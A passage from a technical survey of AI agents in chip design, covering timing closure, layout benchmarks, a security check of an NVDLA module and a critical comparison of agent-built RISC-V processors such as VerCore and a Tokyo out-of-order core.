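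The proofs also leave out much of the chip. In the first version that Hickey submitted, 288 of the 902 one-bit registers came from circuit blocks generated in Lean. The other 614, including those of the RISC-V core, came from ordinary RTL written by agents. In the revised design, the generated blocks make up 12.9% of the logic cells. For the rest, the equivalence check shows that synthesis preserved the RTL's behavior, but the RTL could still be wrong.

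The proofs depend on Lean's kernel and three standard axioms being sound, and on real gates behaving like their mathematical models. They also can't show that a theorem states what Hickey wanted. To reduce the risk of a mismatch, an agent questioned Hickey about the requirements before work began. Afterwards, the agents wrote simpler versions of the theorems and proved that these followed from the full ones. A simpler version may leave something out, but everything it does state has been proved in Lean.

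*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) handles wrong specifications differently. Its Claude Code agents verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, on RISC-V, and may change the specifications of individual functions as they go. The proof of one much simpler theorem about the whole system depends on all of these specifications, so it fails if two of them conflict.

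Hickey argues that AI has made formal verification cheap enough to be essential. The project shows that one person can now attempt formal verification, but Hickey is a specialist in formal methods. The cost is also still unclear. Hickey repeated an early measurement of it, got a result that differed by a factor of 52, and withdrew the measurement the same day.

### Requests that a circuit should refuse

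Functional tests mostly check that permitted actions work. Security checks also have to look for forbidden actions that succeed, which the specification might not list. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an agent system to examine one module of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source AI accelerator. The module receives configuration requests and passes them to other units.

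The system listed what an attacker might want to control, matched the list to a public catalog of known weaknesses, and wrote a testbench. The module forwarded 30 of the 31 test requests to other units without checking whether the sender had permission. The other request went to an unused address. The module couldn't check permissions because its 50-bit request format has no field for the sender's privileges.

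A proof that the module forwards every request correctly would have succeeded despite the missing check. Whether the missing check is dangerous depends on the rest of the chip, since another block could filter requests before they reach the module. Hasan and colleagues tested the module on its own and don't claim that every chip with NVDLA is vulnerable.

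## Meeting the clock rate and producing a layout

A circuit can pass every functional test and still be too slow for its clock. Krishna and colleagues report that Design Conductor began working on VerCore's speed only after the processor matched Spike on all the test programs. This stage is slow even for experienced FPGA engineers, who spend weeks on each design iteration, according to Elsayed (2026) in *Toward Intelligent Static Timing Analysis Agents*.

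### Slack at 1.6 gigahertz

As in the adder example, slack is how much earlier a signal reaches a register than it must. Setup slack equals the required arrival time minus the actual arrival time, and the critical path is the path with the least slack.

VerCore's requirements specified a clock rate of 1.6 gigahertz, so each cycle lasts 625 picoseconds. The core reads instructions and data from external caches, and these inputs were assumed to become valid 70% of the way through the cycle, at 437.5 picoseconds. That leaves 187.5 picoseconds for the logic that uses them. The outputs had to be valid 20% of the way through the cycle, 125 picoseconds after the clock edge, so a memory address could pass through very little logic before leaving the core.

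Suppose, for illustration, that the logic behind an input takes 200 picoseconds and the register needs a stable input for 15:

```text
required arrival = 625   -  15 = 610.0 ps
actual arrival   = 437.5 + 200 = 637.5 ps
slack            = 610 - 637.5 = -27.5 ps
```

Slowing the clock is an expensive way to fix this. The input arrives at a fixed share of the cycle, so only 30% of any added time benefits the logic behind it. To gain 27.5 picoseconds, the cycle would have to grow by about 92, which cuts the clock rate to 1.4 gigahertz. (VerCore ended up at 1.48.)

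A signal can also arrive too early and overwrite a value that the next register is still storing. A slower clock doesn't help with these hold violations, and layout tools usually repair them by adding delay. *TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of timing repairs, leaves out hold violations because an agent can do little about them in the RTL.

### From a timing report to a change

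An agent with access to the layout tools works in a loop:

1. It runs synthesis and place and route with the target clock rate.
2. It reads the timing report, which lists the gates on the worst paths and the delay that each one adds.
3. It traces the worst path back to the RTL and decides what to change.
4. It reruns the checks that the change affects, then starts again.

The third step is the hardest. *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that negative slack can come from the RTL, a wrong timing constraint, the position of large blocks such as memories, or the tool settings. If a signal passes through too many gates, the RTL probably needs to change. If most of the delay is in a long wire, a different placement may be enough.

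VerCore's slowest paths often came from forwarding, which passes a result directly to a later instruction before the processor has written it to a register. The agent's early versions put too much logic on these paths, which it noticed only when it saw the timing results. It then moved some of the forwarding to an earlier pipeline stage and built a multiplier with four balanced stages. It also compared processors that lost one or two clock cycles after a branch. The one-cycle version had a longer critical path, so the agent took each variant through to a layout before choosing between them.

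A good RTL change often moves work from one tick to another. One circuit in TicTacBench is a multiplier that adds four partial results and stores the total. In simplified form, the slow and fast versions look like this:

```verilog
// slow: all the additions come before the register
always @(posedge clk)
  total <= s0 + s1 + s2 + s3;

// fast: the last addition comes after the registers
always @(posedge clk) begin
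  left  <= s0 + s1;
  right <= s2 + s3;
end
assign total = left + right;
```

Engineers call this retiming. The total still appears on the same tick, but the last addition now uses time from the next stage. The worst attempt that kept the four-way sum missed its target by 1.73 nanoseconds. Of the eight agents that Wang and colleagues tested, only the one running GPT-5.4 met the target.

The fast version has more lines of code than the slow one, which shows why Design Conductor was wrong to equate fewer dependent lines with a shorter critical path.

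### Why every change needs new checks

Retiming changes what the registers hold, so the agent has to show that the circuit still gives the same outputs. If it adds a whole pipeline stage, the result arrives one clock cycle later, and the neighboring modules have to accommodate the delay. Changing the layout settings doesn't alter the RTL, so earlier RTL simulations remain valid, but it moves the gates and wires, and a path that was fast enough may become too slow. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's larger rewrites sometimes removed the original bottleneck and created another.

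Small repairs to a layout can also have side effects. In one example from *AgentDRC* (2026), fixing a spacing error meant moving a via (a vertical connection between metal layers) and the metal around it. The repair also needed an extra piece of metal to avoid new errors.

These checks take time. On a 96-core machine, Zhou and colleagues needed 18.3 minutes to take PicoRV32, a small RISC-V core, from RTL to layout, and placement and routing took 90% of that. A timing estimate is available much sooner, after synthesis, but the wire lengths aren't known at that point. Wang and colleagues found that many designs that met their target by this estimate failed after layout.

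A design that meets its timing target after placement can still miss it after routing. In *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a small serial-port controller had 1.59 nanoseconds of slack just before routing but missed its target by 0.445 nanoseconds afterwards.

### Two circuits for one cipher

The second version of Design Conductor built two cores for AES, a standard encryption method. Their differences show how much the best RTL depends on the chip. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles each 128-bit block in ten rounds. In every round, each of the 16 bytes passes through an S-box, a fixed table that replaces it with another byte. Both cores have separate hardware for every round, so they contain the 160 tables mentioned earlier and can accept a new block on every tick.

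Each lookup table in the FPGA has six inputs and one output, so it can store 64 bits. An S-box has 256 entries of eight bits, so each output bit takes four lookup tables and the whole S-box takes 32. The agent stored the S-boxes this way for the FPGA. The core runs at 1 gigahertz, which gives a throughput of 128 gigabits per second.

For the ASAP7 process model, a synthesis tool would have to build the same table from several levels of ordinary gates, and a signal would have to cross all of them in one clock cycle. The agent instead split each S-box into short steps separated by registers, which made the whole pipeline 60 stages deep. This core reaches 3.2 gigahertz, with a throughput of about 410 gigabits per second. The design would suit an FPGA poorly, because even a tiny step there takes up a lookup table.

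Krishna and colleagues write that the agent chose the two designs. For the ASAP7 core, however, the user had already explained that lookup tables would be too slow and told the agent to pipeline the S-boxes deeply. The user therefore supplied the main idea, and the agent worked out how to implement it. The user also said that delay, power and area didn't matter, which removed most of the usual trade-offs. The 3.2 gigahertz figure is for typical transistors, while sign-off for a factory would also cover slow ones.

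### An adder and a search over settings

The user first asked for the floating-point adder to run at 500 megahertz, then switched to another FPGA and asked for 800. Design Conductor reached 896 megahertz by spreading each addition over 11 pipeline stages. The adder can still start a new addition on every clock cycle.

The RTL only partly explains the clock rate. The agent also wrote many scripts that ran the FPGA tools with different synthesis and layout options, compared the results and picked the best strategy. Krishna and colleagues call this search key to the clock rate. Layout tools rely on approximate methods, so a small change in the settings can produce a quite different arrangement of the same circuit. An agent can try far more combinations than an engineer would.

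The adder is faster than the one in the FPGA maker's library, and it has a similar number of stages but uses slightly more lookup tables. That is a good result, but the agent was tuning for one chip, while a library component has to suit many.

*ORFS-agent* (2025) searches OpenROAD's settings in a similar way and needed 40% fewer iterations than the standard automatic tuner. Changing settings can't fix every slow circuit, though. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) tested agents on layouts that missed a speed target. Three representative systems succeeded in 20% to 84% of runs when one changed setting had caused the problem, but in only 8% to 20% when the circuit itself needed restructuring. There were few restructuring tasks and the models were fairly small, so stronger agents may well do better.

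### Choosing the wrong repair

Design Conductor also made the opposite mistake of restructuring circuits that didn't need it. Examples are the attempt to deepen VerCore's pipeline and the RTL rewrites described earlier, where a small script edit would have worked. A deeper pipeline can raise the clock rate, but the processor then usually loses more ticks after a branch. VerCore's requirements allowed an average of only 1.5 ticks per instruction, so a faster clock could still have led to a worse design.

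An agent can rewrite RTL with little effort, which may be why it is so ready to do it. This is useful when a design does need restructuring. When Krishna and colleagues changed the timing target for the accelerator VerTQ, the agent reworked large parts of the design to meet the new one.

Design Conductor also sometimes set its clock targets too high. An unrealistic target makes the tools spend area and power on larger gates, and it makes so many paths fail that the timing report is less useful for finding the important ones. Wang and colleagues criticize the RTLLM benchmark for using a clock period of 0.1 nanoseconds, which every design misses. But a slightly ambitious target can be informative. Hsu's design in *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* missed a 640-picosecond target by 6.65 picoseconds, which exposed 27 paths that larger gates alone couldn't fix.

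Other agents misjudge timing in similar ways. Wang and colleagues had a model sort the failures in TicTacBench by cause. For the weaker agents, more than three quarters of failures came from not using the timing report properly, exploring too few alternatives or trusting an estimate made before layout. The stronger agents mostly avoided these mistakes but chose circuit structures that were still too slow. With written instructions based on the failures, MiniMax M2.7 solved 11 of the 30 tasks, up from 7, but GPT-5.4 improved only from 16 to 17.

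### How often agents finish cleanly

Agents can now often complete all the steps, but the result may still contain errors. In *AI Agents for Automatic Chip Design from Specification to GDS*, a student project at Arizona State University, Rauniyar connected a GPT model to OpenROAD and asked for five small circuits. A sequence detector, a dot product and an exponential function passed, but a 16-bit multiplier had 15 setup violations and a digital filter had 29. Five circuits are too few to estimate a success rate, but the two failures make sense because both circuits involve a lot of arithmetic, which tends to create long paths.

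TicTacBench gives a better estimate for timing. GPT-5.4 did best, solving 16 of the 30 tasks, and seven tasks were not solved by any agent. The agents could read reports from the original layout but couldn't run a new one before submitting, so an agent that could do both would probably solve more. On average, every agent's repairs increased area multiplied by delay, so the circuits grew by more than they sped up.

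When Zhou and colleagues asked agents to make PicoRV32 faster, Codex, a newer agent, reached 181.7 megahertz, compared with 99.0 for the benchmark's reference solution. The result came from timing analysis, apparently without a full layout, so some of the gain might disappear after routing.

OpenLayout tests the layout stage separately. It starts from a finished netlist and uses commercial tools with a real 28-nanometer process from TSMC. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it produced these layouts:

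| Design | Cells | Worst slack, ns | Layout-rule violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elevator controller | 176 | 0.622 | 0 |
| 16-bit multiplier | 342 | 0.251 | 0 |
| Serial-port controller | 368 | −0.090 | 0 |
| TinyRISCV processor | 15,012 | 0.021 | 0 |
| AES-256 encryption | 15,516 | 0.119 | 0 |
| Ethernet controller | 35,172 | 5.530 | 0 |
| Systolic array (matrix multiplier) | 41,198 | 0.002 | 0 |
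| NVDLA accelerator, small | 270,072 | 0.002 | 19 |
| Open910 processor | 754,981 | 0.008 | 125 |
| NVDLA accelerator, large | 1,478,865 | 0.021 | 85 |

Six of the ten layouts are clean. The three largest meet their clock targets but break rules such as those on wire width and spacing, and a factory would normally want those violations fixed. Some clock targets were also easy to meet. The Ethernet controller needed less than half of its 10-nanosecond cycle. Li and colleagues didn't check whether the wires in the layouts match the netlist, so even a clean layout could contain a wrong connection.

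The agent had a lot of human help in the form of scripts and repair guides based on senior engineers' experience. A simpler system that could only look up passages in manuals and guidebooks ran into errors on all ten designs by the time it had laid out the power wiring.

Much of the difficulty is in writing correct tool commands. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing scripts for two commercial layout tools, and the best model, GPT-5.5, got fewer than half right on the first attempt. About 92% of the failed scripts used the right command with wrong or missing arguments. An agent that sees the error message can fix many of these mistakes, but not always in time. *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that added instructions helped agents with individual steps but didn't ensure that they finished the whole flow.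 Commands that depend on the tool's version or mode were a major cause of failure.

The rule violations that remain at the end are hard in a different way, because fixing them requires reasoning about shapes. Liu and colleagues collected violations that layout tools had failed to remove. Claude Opus 5 cleared all of them in 55% of its runs, compared with 95% for violations the researchers had planted. Three other models repaired about 60% of the leftover violations that needed a single edit, but at most 18% of those that needed several. The researchers limited each attempt to about eight actions, and success on the leftover violations was still rising at the largest limit they tried.

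## Processors built by agents

A small RISC-V processor is a convenient test for an agent. The base instruction set has only about 40 instructions, the Spike simulator gives the correct output for any program, and open-source tools can lay out the finished design. A processor is still harder to design than an adder or a cipher core, because the instructions in its pipeline affect one another. Researchers had designed a few processors with AI before coding agents could attempt one.

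### Earlier machine-designed processors

In the 2023 Chip-Chat project, researchers at New York University developed an 8-bit processor in conversation with GPT-4. The model wrote the Verilog but couldn't run anything, so an engineer ran the tools and pasted the errors back. The project reached a small tape-out. In *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, Kundu repeats a report that GPT-4 designed the entire processor. Hsu more accurately notes that the work took extensive human guidance.

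The Chinese Academy of Sciences produced a processor the same year without any language model. Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, derived the circuit from examples of inputs and correct outputs. For one output bit, their algorithm works roughly like this:

1. It samples random inputs and obtains the correct output for each.
2. If all the outputs are 0, or all are 1, it assumes that the output is constant.
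3. Otherwise it picks one input bit, separates the case where that bit is 0 from the case where it is 1, and starts again on each.

For an OR gate, the first sampled outputs include both 0s and 1s, so the algorithm splits on the first input. When that input is 1, the output is always 1, so the branch is finished. When it is 0, the output still varies, so the algorithm splits again on the second input, which determines the output. The processor had 1,798 input bits and 1,826 output bits, and splitting on every input bit would never finish in practice. The algorithm therefore merged branches that behaved alike, which kept the circuit to about a million nodes. The process took less than five hours.

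A branch can look constant because the samples missed a rare exception, and random tests have the same weakness. More samples reduce this risk but don't eliminate it.

People also supplied more than examples. The inputs and outputs included the registers and the program counter, so somebody had already decided what the processor would store from one clock cycle to the next. For a version with a two-stage pipeline, the researchers had to supply the pipeline's internal state too. And because the algorithm needs the correct output for any input it samples, a trusted model of the processor has to exist first.

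The academy had the chip manufactured. It ran at 300 megahertz and booted Linux. On Dhrystone, an old speed benchmark, it performed about as well as Intel's 486SX from 1991. The 486SX ran at 33 megahertz or less, so the new chip did at most about a ninth as much work per clock cycle. The chip's existence contradicts Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*, which reports that no AI-designed chip exists as physical silicon.

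The academy's 2025 QiMeng project included language-model agents, one for hardware and one for software. However, its faster processor, which can start more than one instruction per clock tick, came from extending the method of learning from examples.

### The VerCore run

Verkor ran Design Conductor on VerCore in December 2025. The agent received 219 words of requirements, which settled quite a lot:

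| Subject | What the requirements fixed |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction set | RV32I, the 32-bit base set, plus multiplication (Zmmul) but no division; no compressed instructions |
| Organization | Five stages, one instruction at a time, in program order; registers built from flip-flops |
| Connections | Clock, reset, and 32-bit interfaces to an instruction cache and a data cache outside the core |
| Goals | The highest possible CoreMark score, 1.6 gigahertz, at most 1.5 ticks per instruction on average |
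| Layout | OpenROAD's scripts and the ASAP7 process, with set arrival times for inputs and outputs |
| Checking | A test that compares the core with Spike cycle by cycle |

Verkor also supplied Spike, the RISC-V manuals and RISC-V compiler tools. The agent had to decide where in the pipeline to handle branches, how to pass results between instructions and how to build the multiplier. It also wrote all the RTL and the tests, and ran the layout tools.

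The agent began with a design proposal and kept revising it, even after seeing the timing of finished layouts. In this proposal, the processor decides whether to take a branch while decoding the instruction, in the second stage. By then it has fetched only one instruction past the branch, so a taken branch wastes one clock cycle. But a branch decided this early may need a value that an earlier instruction hasn't yet written to its register, so the processor forwards values to the decode stage from all three later stages. If the previous instruction is still loading the value from memory, the branch has to wait. The design handles multiplication more simply but more slowly, by stopping the whole pipeline until the product is ready.

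The proposal takes the cache interface details from a file, `cache_model.v`, that the requirements don't mention. Krishna and colleagues describe the 219-word document as the only user input, so the agent may have written the file itself.

The subagent that traced the plan for the multiplier listed no critical issues, two major concerns and three minor ones, and approved the design "with minor concerns". The agent then wrote the modules and compared the assembled processor with Spike. This comparison exposed the pipeline-flush bug. The test programs included MD5, a checksum algorithm.

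The agent then worked on speed and built the competing pipelines, which lose either one or two ticks after a taken branch. The two-tick version has more time to compare the operands but loses more ticks. Suppose 15 of every 100 instructions are taken branches and nothing else causes a delay. The one-tick version then needs 115 ticks per 100 instructions and the two-tick version needs 130, so the two-tick version would need a 13% faster clock to run as fast.

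An engineer might choose by estimate, because fully laying out both versions takes so much work. Design Conductor laid out every variant and chose the one-tick version after concluding that it could meet the clock target despite its longer critical path.

Verkor stopped the agent once it had used a set number of tokens, about 12 hours after the start. The best layout at that point had a predicted clock rate of 1.48 gigahertz, 7.5% short of the 1.6 requested. Without caches, the core takes up 2,809 square micrometers, so more than 300 copies would fit in a square millimeter. The multiplier can run at 2.57 gigahertz on its own, so it doesn't limit the core's clock rate.

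### What a CoreMark score of 3261 means

CoreMark is a small program that sorts lists, multiplies matrices and processes text, and its score is the number of rounds per second. Dividing by the clock rate shows how much a processor gets done per tick:

```text
3261 rounds per second / 1480 MHz = 2.20 CoreMark per MHz
```

That is an unremarkable figure for a core of this kind. The open-source VexRiscv, in its fastest published configuration, reaches 2.57.

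Krishna and colleagues compare VerCore with the Celeron SU2300, an Intel laptop chip that ran at 1.2 gigahertz. If the two scored equally, the Celeron's score would be about 2.7 per megahertz. The comparison favors VerCore because the Celeron's score comes from a physical chip with real caches, while VerCore's combines a simulated tick count with a predicted clock rate. In the published part of the proposal, VerCore's caches also return data within the same tick, and no signal indicates when data isn't in the cache. CoreMark is so small that this hardly affects the score, but a large program would run much more slowly with real memory.

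### Had the models seen it all before?

Open-source RISC-V cores with five stages are easy to find online, so the models had probably read several. In a footnote to their second paper, Krishna and colleagues acknowledge this objection but call it "specious" without arguing the point. Elsewhere in the paper, they note that the second version of Design Conductor built VerTQ, an accelerator for which they know of no earlier hardware. This is good evidence that the second version can work without a template, but weak evidence about VerCore, because Verkor rebuilt the harness and switched to newer models between the two designs.

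The agent did not simply paste in an existing processor. Its early versions had a broken pipeline flush and forwarding paths that were much too long, and a copy of a finished core would have had neither problem.

But training data can help in subtler ways. Krishna and colleagues write that the agent "discovered" its Booth-Wallace multiplier and essentially rediscovered the critical path of the original MIPS processor from the 1980s. Both are standard material in computer design courses, so the models more likely reproduced them from training data. A processor with an unfamiliar instruction set would be a better test. Chip-Chat's processor had its own instruction set, but it was designed with far more human help.

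A company that needs a small RISC-V core can download a good one for free. VerCore is interesting mainly as a sign that agents could design circuits nobody has published, but their training data would no longer help them there.

### How much the specification did

An experienced designer chose the specification's 219 words, which fix the number of stages and when signals arrive. The limit on ticks per instruction turned out to be essential. After the first run, Krishna and colleagues wrote that the specification must be very tight and measurable, and that experienced architects remain critical. Tom's Hardware reports their estimate that a production-ready chip would still need five to ten experts to guide the agent.

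Verkor's answer to this objection is the second version, which Krishna and colleagues say can start from a concept and write its own specification. The evidence partly supports this. For VerTQ, the agent worked out the architecture and interfaces, whereas VerCore's requirements had specified the five stages and the interfaces. But the user's instructions for VerTQ were longer than VerCore's requirements. They set the clock rate, number formats and number of bits for the compression, and came with a research paper and a working software version.

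Another project, which added a feature to an existing network switch, used instructions several times as long as VerCore's. The user specified how many adders to build, how to buffer the data and what to do when two units needed to send at once. That run took less than a third as long as VerCore's, though the job was smaller. People can now leave more of the design to the agent, but they still specify the details they care about.

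### Is VerCore "Linux-capable"?

The title of the first VerCore paper describes a "Linux-capable" processor. An operating system has to be able to interrupt a program, do something else and resume the program later, and the base instructions alone don't provide this. *UETRV_Pcore*, the design document of an open 32-bit processor that can run Linux, lists the usual additions:

| Feature | Why Linux uses it | UETRV_Pcore | VerCore's published design |
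| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control and status registers | To record why a program stopped and where to resume | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Interrupts | To take control back from a running program | Yes | No interrupt input |
| Privilege levels | To stop programs from changing the system | Three | Not mentioned |
| Virtual memory | To give each program its own memory | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Atomic instructions | To build locks for shared data | Yes | Not requested |

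Other projects have made similar additions. VLSI Solution's *VSRV1*, another 32-bit core for Linux, has control registers and a supervisor level. Salmen writes in *SoomRV-GF180MCU* that the SoomRV core could run Linux once it gained RISC-V's privileged features, including virtual memory.

According to Tom's Hardware, Verkor says that VerCore can run a variant of uClinux in simulation. Because uClinux is a version of Linux for processors without virtual memory, VerCore's lack of virtual memory would not be an obstacle. But uClinux still needs a timer interrupt and a way to enter the kernel when a program requests a service or causes an error. VerCore could have a timer inside the core, and the missing features might be described at the end of the design proposal, which Krishna and colleagues omit. The simulation could also have used a modified core.

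The requirements and the published part of the proposal describe a processor that can't run standard Linux. The RTL would settle whether Verkor's core can, since anyone could search it for the control registers and the logic that enters the kernel. Verkor announced that it would publish the RTL and build scripts by the end of April 2026 and show the core on an FPGA in July. By contrast, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' chip booted Linux on real silicon. It has no multiplication instructions, but it does have atomic instructions and control registers.

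### A similar clock rate for under ten dollars

Verkor used a proprietary harness, cloud servers and models it didn't name. In May 2026, Kai-Chieh Hsu, an independent researcher, reported reaching similar clock rates with Claude Code on one desktop computer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did nearly all the work, and Claude Opus 4.6 helped plan the pipelined version. Both models came out after Verkor's run.

Hsu wrote a specification of 50 to 100 lines for each of four runs and then left the agent alone:

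| Run | Process | Clock rate | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple core, one tick per instruction | SkyWater, 130 nm | 100 MHz | 66 min | $3.60 |
| Five-stage pipeline | SkyWater, 130 nm | 124 MHz | 46 min | $2.59 |
| Same RTL, new process | ASAP7, 7 nm (predictive) | 1.50 GHz | 30 min | $2.70 |
| Same RTL, tighter target | ASAP7, 7 nm (predictive) | 1.55 GHz, estimated | 12 min | $0.91 |

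The total cost was $9.80 at public prices, and a $200 monthly subscription covered it. The 1.55 gigahertz figure in the title of Hsu's paper comes from the run that missed its target. The third run is the better comparison with VerCore. It met its target on the first attempt, without changes to the RTL, and its layout broke no spacing rules.

Hsu's agent ran 40 standard test programs on the simple core and on Spike. Spike executed exactly 4,991 more instructions than the core in every test. Hsu attributes the constant difference to Spike's communication with its host computer and concludes that the two ran the same sequence. The counts alone don't quite prove this, because two different sequences can have the same length, but the tests also check their own results. The agent then compared the order in which the pipelined core and the simple core finished their instructions. Finally, it repeated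 the tests in simulation on the gates of each finished layout. These simulations gave every gate the same nominal delay, so they tested the logic but not the timing, which the layout tools checked.

Hsu's core is an easier design than VerCore. It has no multiplier, it loses two ticks after a taken branch, and Hsu reports neither a CoreMark score nor tight limits on when signals enter and leave the core. Hsu's agent also started with ASAP7 settings from a RISC-V example that comes with OpenROAD. Still, Hsu's ordinary five-stage pipeline reached 1.5 gigahertz in ASAP7 without any tuning, so VerCore's 1.48 gigahertz is not impressive by itself. The harder part of Verkor's work was fitting a multiplier and a one-tick branch into the same cycle.

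The difference in token use is harder to judge. Hsu's four runs used about 25 million tokens, nearly all of it text that the model had processed before, and Hsu estimates that this is roughly four orders of magnitude less than VerCore used. Tom's Hardware likewise reports that VerCore took "many tens of billions of tokens", but Krishna and colleagues use that phrase for what a chip design agent must be able to handle, and they give no count for the VerCore run. Even 30 billion tokens would be about 1,200 times Hsu's total, closer to three orders of magnitude than four.

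Hsu did not repeat any of the runs. In ten earlier runs, the agent made an average of 2.8 RTL mistakes per run, but all ten ended with a clean layout.

### An out-of-order core from Tokyo

VerCore and Hsu's core execute instructions one at a time, in program order. Faster processors start several at once and let later instructions go ahead while earlier ones wait for data. They must track which results depend on which and make everything appear to have happened in the original order. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes how agents at the University of Tokyo built such a core, which can handle three instructions per clock cycle.

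The agents started from a very simple core and extended it in stages. Itoh and Kadomoto measured each stage on an FPGA board:

| Stage | CoreMark per MHz | Clock | Rounds per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tick per instruction | 1.36 | 25 MHz | 34 |
| Five-stage pipeline | 2.87 | 100 MHz | 287 |
| Two instructions at once, in order | 3.32 | 100 MHz | 332 |
| Three at once, out of order | 5.44 | 100 MHz | 544 |
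| Final version | 5.61 | 130 MHz | 731 |

A person supervised the work throughout, setting the goals for each stage, proposing major steps such as out-of-order execution, approving the results and deciding when to stop. The agents did the detailed design, wrote the RTL, tested it and looked for the causes of problems. For some of the work, GPT models or Claude Opus 5.5 assigned and reviewed tasks, and a smaller Qwen model carried them out.

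Detailed records exist for three of the changes in the final core, all late improvements. For these, the agents produced 29 candidate designs, simulated 27, put six through the FPGA layout tools and ran two on the board. The supervisor sent 11 messages over the same period, so the agents were far from unsupervised, but the supervisor didn't review every attempt.

Itoh and Kadomoto report that the new core's 5.61 rounds per second per megahertz is higher than the published figures for comparable open-source cores on FPGAs. The closest is NaxRiscv at 5.02, which the new core exceeds by 12%. However, NaxRiscv runs at 155 megahertz and completes about 778 rounds per second, so it is slightly faster overall than the new core. It also uses fewer than half as many lookup tables as the new core. NaxRiscv's figures come from a faster grade of FPGA and different memory and compiler settings, so these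 comparisons are not exact.

### The predictor that looked faster

Simulating the full benchmark, 8,000 rounds of CoreMark, took 3.9 hours. Laying out the design for the FPGA and running the benchmark on it took 24.5 minutes. The agents therefore used short simulations to find promising changes and the FPGA to check them.

One candidate had a better branch predictor, the circuit that guesses which way a branch will go so the processor can fetch the right instructions early. The candidate used fewer clock cycles than the existing core over 10 rounds, but 9.98% more in an 8,000-round run on the board. The agent repeated the board run, got the same count and rejected the candidate. The full simulation confirmed the count more than three hours later.

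Another agent then measured the rounds one at a time. Up to round 237, the new version was indeed 2.6% faster. At round 238 it abruptly became slower and stayed that way.

The fault was in a second predictor, which the change hadn't been meant to affect. In an out-of-order core, a load from memory can run before earlier stores have finished. If one of those stores turns out to write to the same address, the load has read an old value and has to run again. To avoid this, the core remembers which loads caused trouble and makes them wait. The slowdown came about in four steps:

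1. A load ran too early and had to be repeated.
2. The core recorded the value 7 for that load, which made it wait for older stores to finish.
3. Because the load now always waited, it never ran too early again.
4. The core updated its record only when a load had to be repeated, so the 7 stayed there for good.

The waiting load also took up a place in the queue for memory instructions, which held up other instructions. Engineers call this an absorbing state, because the circuit can enter it but not leave. The coordinating agent asked for a fix without such a state and chose one that clears the record instead of storing a 7. With this fix, the sudden slowdown disappeared from a 400-round simulation. The final core includes it.

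Comparing the processor with a reference model could not have found this fault, because the processor computed every result correctly. A simulation of 300 rounds would have shown it in about nine minutes, but nobody knew beforehand that 10 rounds were too few, and using the board avoided having to guess how many were enough.

VerCore's own score probably comes from a short run too. CoreMark's rules require a run of at least ten seconds, which is nearly 15 billion ticks at 1.48 gigahertz. Simulating that many ticks at the speed of the Tokyo simulation would take about 40 hours, but Verkor's entire run lasted 12. VerCore is simpler and would simulate faster, but hardly fast enough to leave time for everything else the agent did in those 12 hours. A short run is less worrying for VerCore than for the Tokyo core, because VerCore doesn't predict branches and has little internal history that could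 slow it down later.

### The designs side by side

In the names of the instruction sets, RV32I is the base set, M adds multiplication and division, and A adds atomic instructions.

| Design | Instruction set | Human input | Level of evidence | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-Chat, 2023 | Its own, 8-bit | Conversation throughout | Taped out | No comparable score |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2023 | RV32IA | Input-output examples and the choice of registers | Manufactured | 300 MHz; similar to an Intel 486SX |
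| VerCore | RV32I and Zmmul | 219 words, plus tools and manuals | Laid out | 1.48 GHz, predicted; 2.20 CoreMark per MHz, simulated |
| Hsu's five-stage core | RV32I | 50 to 100 lines per run | Laid out | 1.50 GHz, predicted; no CoreMark score |
| Tokyo core | RV32IM | Goals, major steps and approval throughout | Running on an FPGA | 130 MHz and 5.61 CoreMark per MHz, measured |

The clock rates of the last three can't be ranked because an FPGA is much slower than a dedicated chip with the same logic, and nobody has laid out the Tokyo core for ASAP7. CoreMark per megahertz is easier to compare between FPGAs and dedicated chips, but it is higher for cores that do more work in each clock cycle, and the Tokyo core needs far more logic to do so. Neither score includes the long waits for main memory that slow down most computers, because the Tokyo core keeps its program and data in small memories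 on the FPGA and VerCore's score assumes ideal caches.

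## Letting agents choose the architecture

People largely decided what kind of processor VerCore and the Tokyo core would be, and the agents worked out how to build it.

Architectural choices are harder to check than correctness. The Spike simulator can show whether a processor runs a program correctly, but no reference model can show whether it should have a larger cache or a better branch predictor. That depends on which programs people will run and how much area and power each option takes. Architects decide by modeling the options and measuring them, and agents can do the same with far more options.

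### Search by proposal

Most of these searches work like a series of sieves:

1. An agent reads an existing design and its past scores, and proposes a change.
2. A quick check rejects the change if it doesn't compile or needs too much hardware.
3. A fast model of the processor runs short pieces of several programs and gives the design a score.
4. The best designs go on to slower and more accurate tests, such as longer simulations or a layout.

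ChampSim, a simulator that many researchers use, imitates a processor's timing without describing its gates. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a search system from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, that relies on ChampSim. They report that simulating a billion instructions, which a real chip executes in less than a second, can still take over 12 hours. To finish each run within an hour during the search, they stopped it at 100 million instructions or fewer.

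Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, and each takes one machine-hour to test briefly or 12 to test in full. Testing them all in full would take 12,000 machine-hours, while testing them all briefly and then only the best 20 in full would take 1,240. The short test can mislead, though, as it did with the Tokyo core's branch predictor.

Searches also differ in which designs they keep. NVIDIA's HORIZON builds each attempt on the best design so far. An evolutionary search keeps a collection, including some weaker designs, and has the model modify or combine them. An idea that doesn't help yet can then survive until another change makes it useful.

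### Seventy-three changes to a small core

A project called auto-arch-tournament keeps only one design. The project copied a method that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had used on AI training (AI Beat, 2026). Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements (Fortune, 2026).

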